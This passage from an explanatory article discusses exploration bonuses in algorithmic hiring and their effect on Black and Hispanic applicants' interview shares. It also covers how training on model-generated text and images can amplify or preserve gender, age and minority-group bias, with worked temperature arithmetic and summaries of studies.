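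| Group | Hires so far | Did well | Estimate | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 65% |
| B at first | 5 | 2 | 40% | 62% |
| B after 20 more hires | 25 | 14 | 56% | 66% |

If B's true rate had been 40 per cent, the bonus would have shrunk until the firm stopped hiring from B, after hiring about 20 more people. Roughly eight of them would have done well, compared with 12 of 20 from A, so finding this out would have meant about four more bad hires than hiring from A.

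Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried this on 88,666 applications made from 2016 to 2019 for consulting, finance and data-science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent on the resume alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built a conventional model that chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, and an exploring model that added what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus" for applicants about whom the data gave the least information.

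| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The conventional model chose much better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, but cut these applicants' share of interviews by more than half. The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but it gave Black and Hispanic applicants almost six times as large a share of interviews. Even when the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, it selected a larger share of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees than the recruiters did. That matters in the United States, where a bonus for an applicant's race would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

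The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated how those applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar resumes. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't record, but the recruiters had never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the models. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not good at spotting hidden weaknesses.

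This was a simulation on old records, and the models could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed, so a live trial might go differently. Exploration also fixes only missing data. An interview counted as a success if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so if the interviewers were prejudiced, more interviews would only have produced more prejudiced labels.

### Generated text and pictures as training data

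Much of what people see online exaggerates stereotypes before any model adds to it. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared pictures with text from sites such as Google and Wikipedia and found stronger gender bias in the pictures. People who searched for pictures of occupations also held more biased beliefs afterwards than people who searched for written descriptions.

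It is often unclear whether a stereotype distorts the world or accurately reflects its inequalities. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan (Nature, 2025) avoided this problem by studying age, because census figures show no systematic age difference between men and women in the American workforce. Yet in nearly 1.4 million online pictures and videos, women looked younger than men, especially in well-paid, high-status occupations, and nine language models had learned the same association. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for pictures of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

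In one study, ChatGPT wrote resumes that portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men. When it rated resumes, it scored older men highest. If people post such resumes online as samples, a later model may learn from them that women have shorter careers. The study did not test this last step.

Whether the bias then grows depends on how the model writes. Suppose 70 per cent of sentences about engineers use "he" and the rest use "she". A model that picks each word as often as it occurred in training will also write "he" 70 per cent of the time, and the bias stays the same. But developers often use a setting called temperature, $T$, to make a model favour likelier words. If $p$ is the share of "he" in the training text, the share in the output is

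$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

With $T$ = 0.5, 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. The table shows the share of "he" in the training text of four successive models. In the middle two columns, each model learns only from its predecessor's output, and in the last column, four-fifths of the text is still the original human writing.

| Model | $T$ = 1 | $T$ = 0.5 | $T$ = 0.5, mostly human text |
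|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 84% | 73% |
| Third | 70% | 97% | 74% |
| Fourth | 70% | Nearly 100% | 74% |

Experiments on successive models are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. In 2023 Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto added models' outputs to their training data in image and language tasks. They found that bias stayed more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that rare content disappeared first when each language model was trained on the previous model's text. They also found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

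Rare groups can vanish from generated data even at a temperature of 1. If a group appears in 1 per cent of texts and a model generates 100 texts to train its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the group, in which case the successor can't learn about it from that data. Sierra Wyllie and colleagues found in 2024 that minority groups became less represented over generations of image models even when the first dataset was balanced. They reduced the harm by choosing more balanced training examples, so a developer who controls the generated data can use it to reduce a bias.

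Tianwei Chen and colleagues got less consistent results the same year. They gradually replaced the photographs in two standard datasets with images generated by Stable Diffusion and trained new models on the mixture. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others.

Newer models may also add less distortion. *Bias of AI-generated content* compares model-written news with articles from The New York Times and Reuters. On average, the male or female share of gendered words differed from the original articles by 32 percentage points for GPT-2 and 15 for ChatGPT. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show that either model wrote too much about men.

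Nobody has traced a rise in prejudice in a commercial model to text written by an earlier one. Developers seldom publish how much of their training data is machine-written, and they change their filters and preference training between versions, which could hide or outweigh the effect. Changes in people's language are easier to see. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, academics giving talks on YouTube more often said "delve" and other words that ChatGPT favours.
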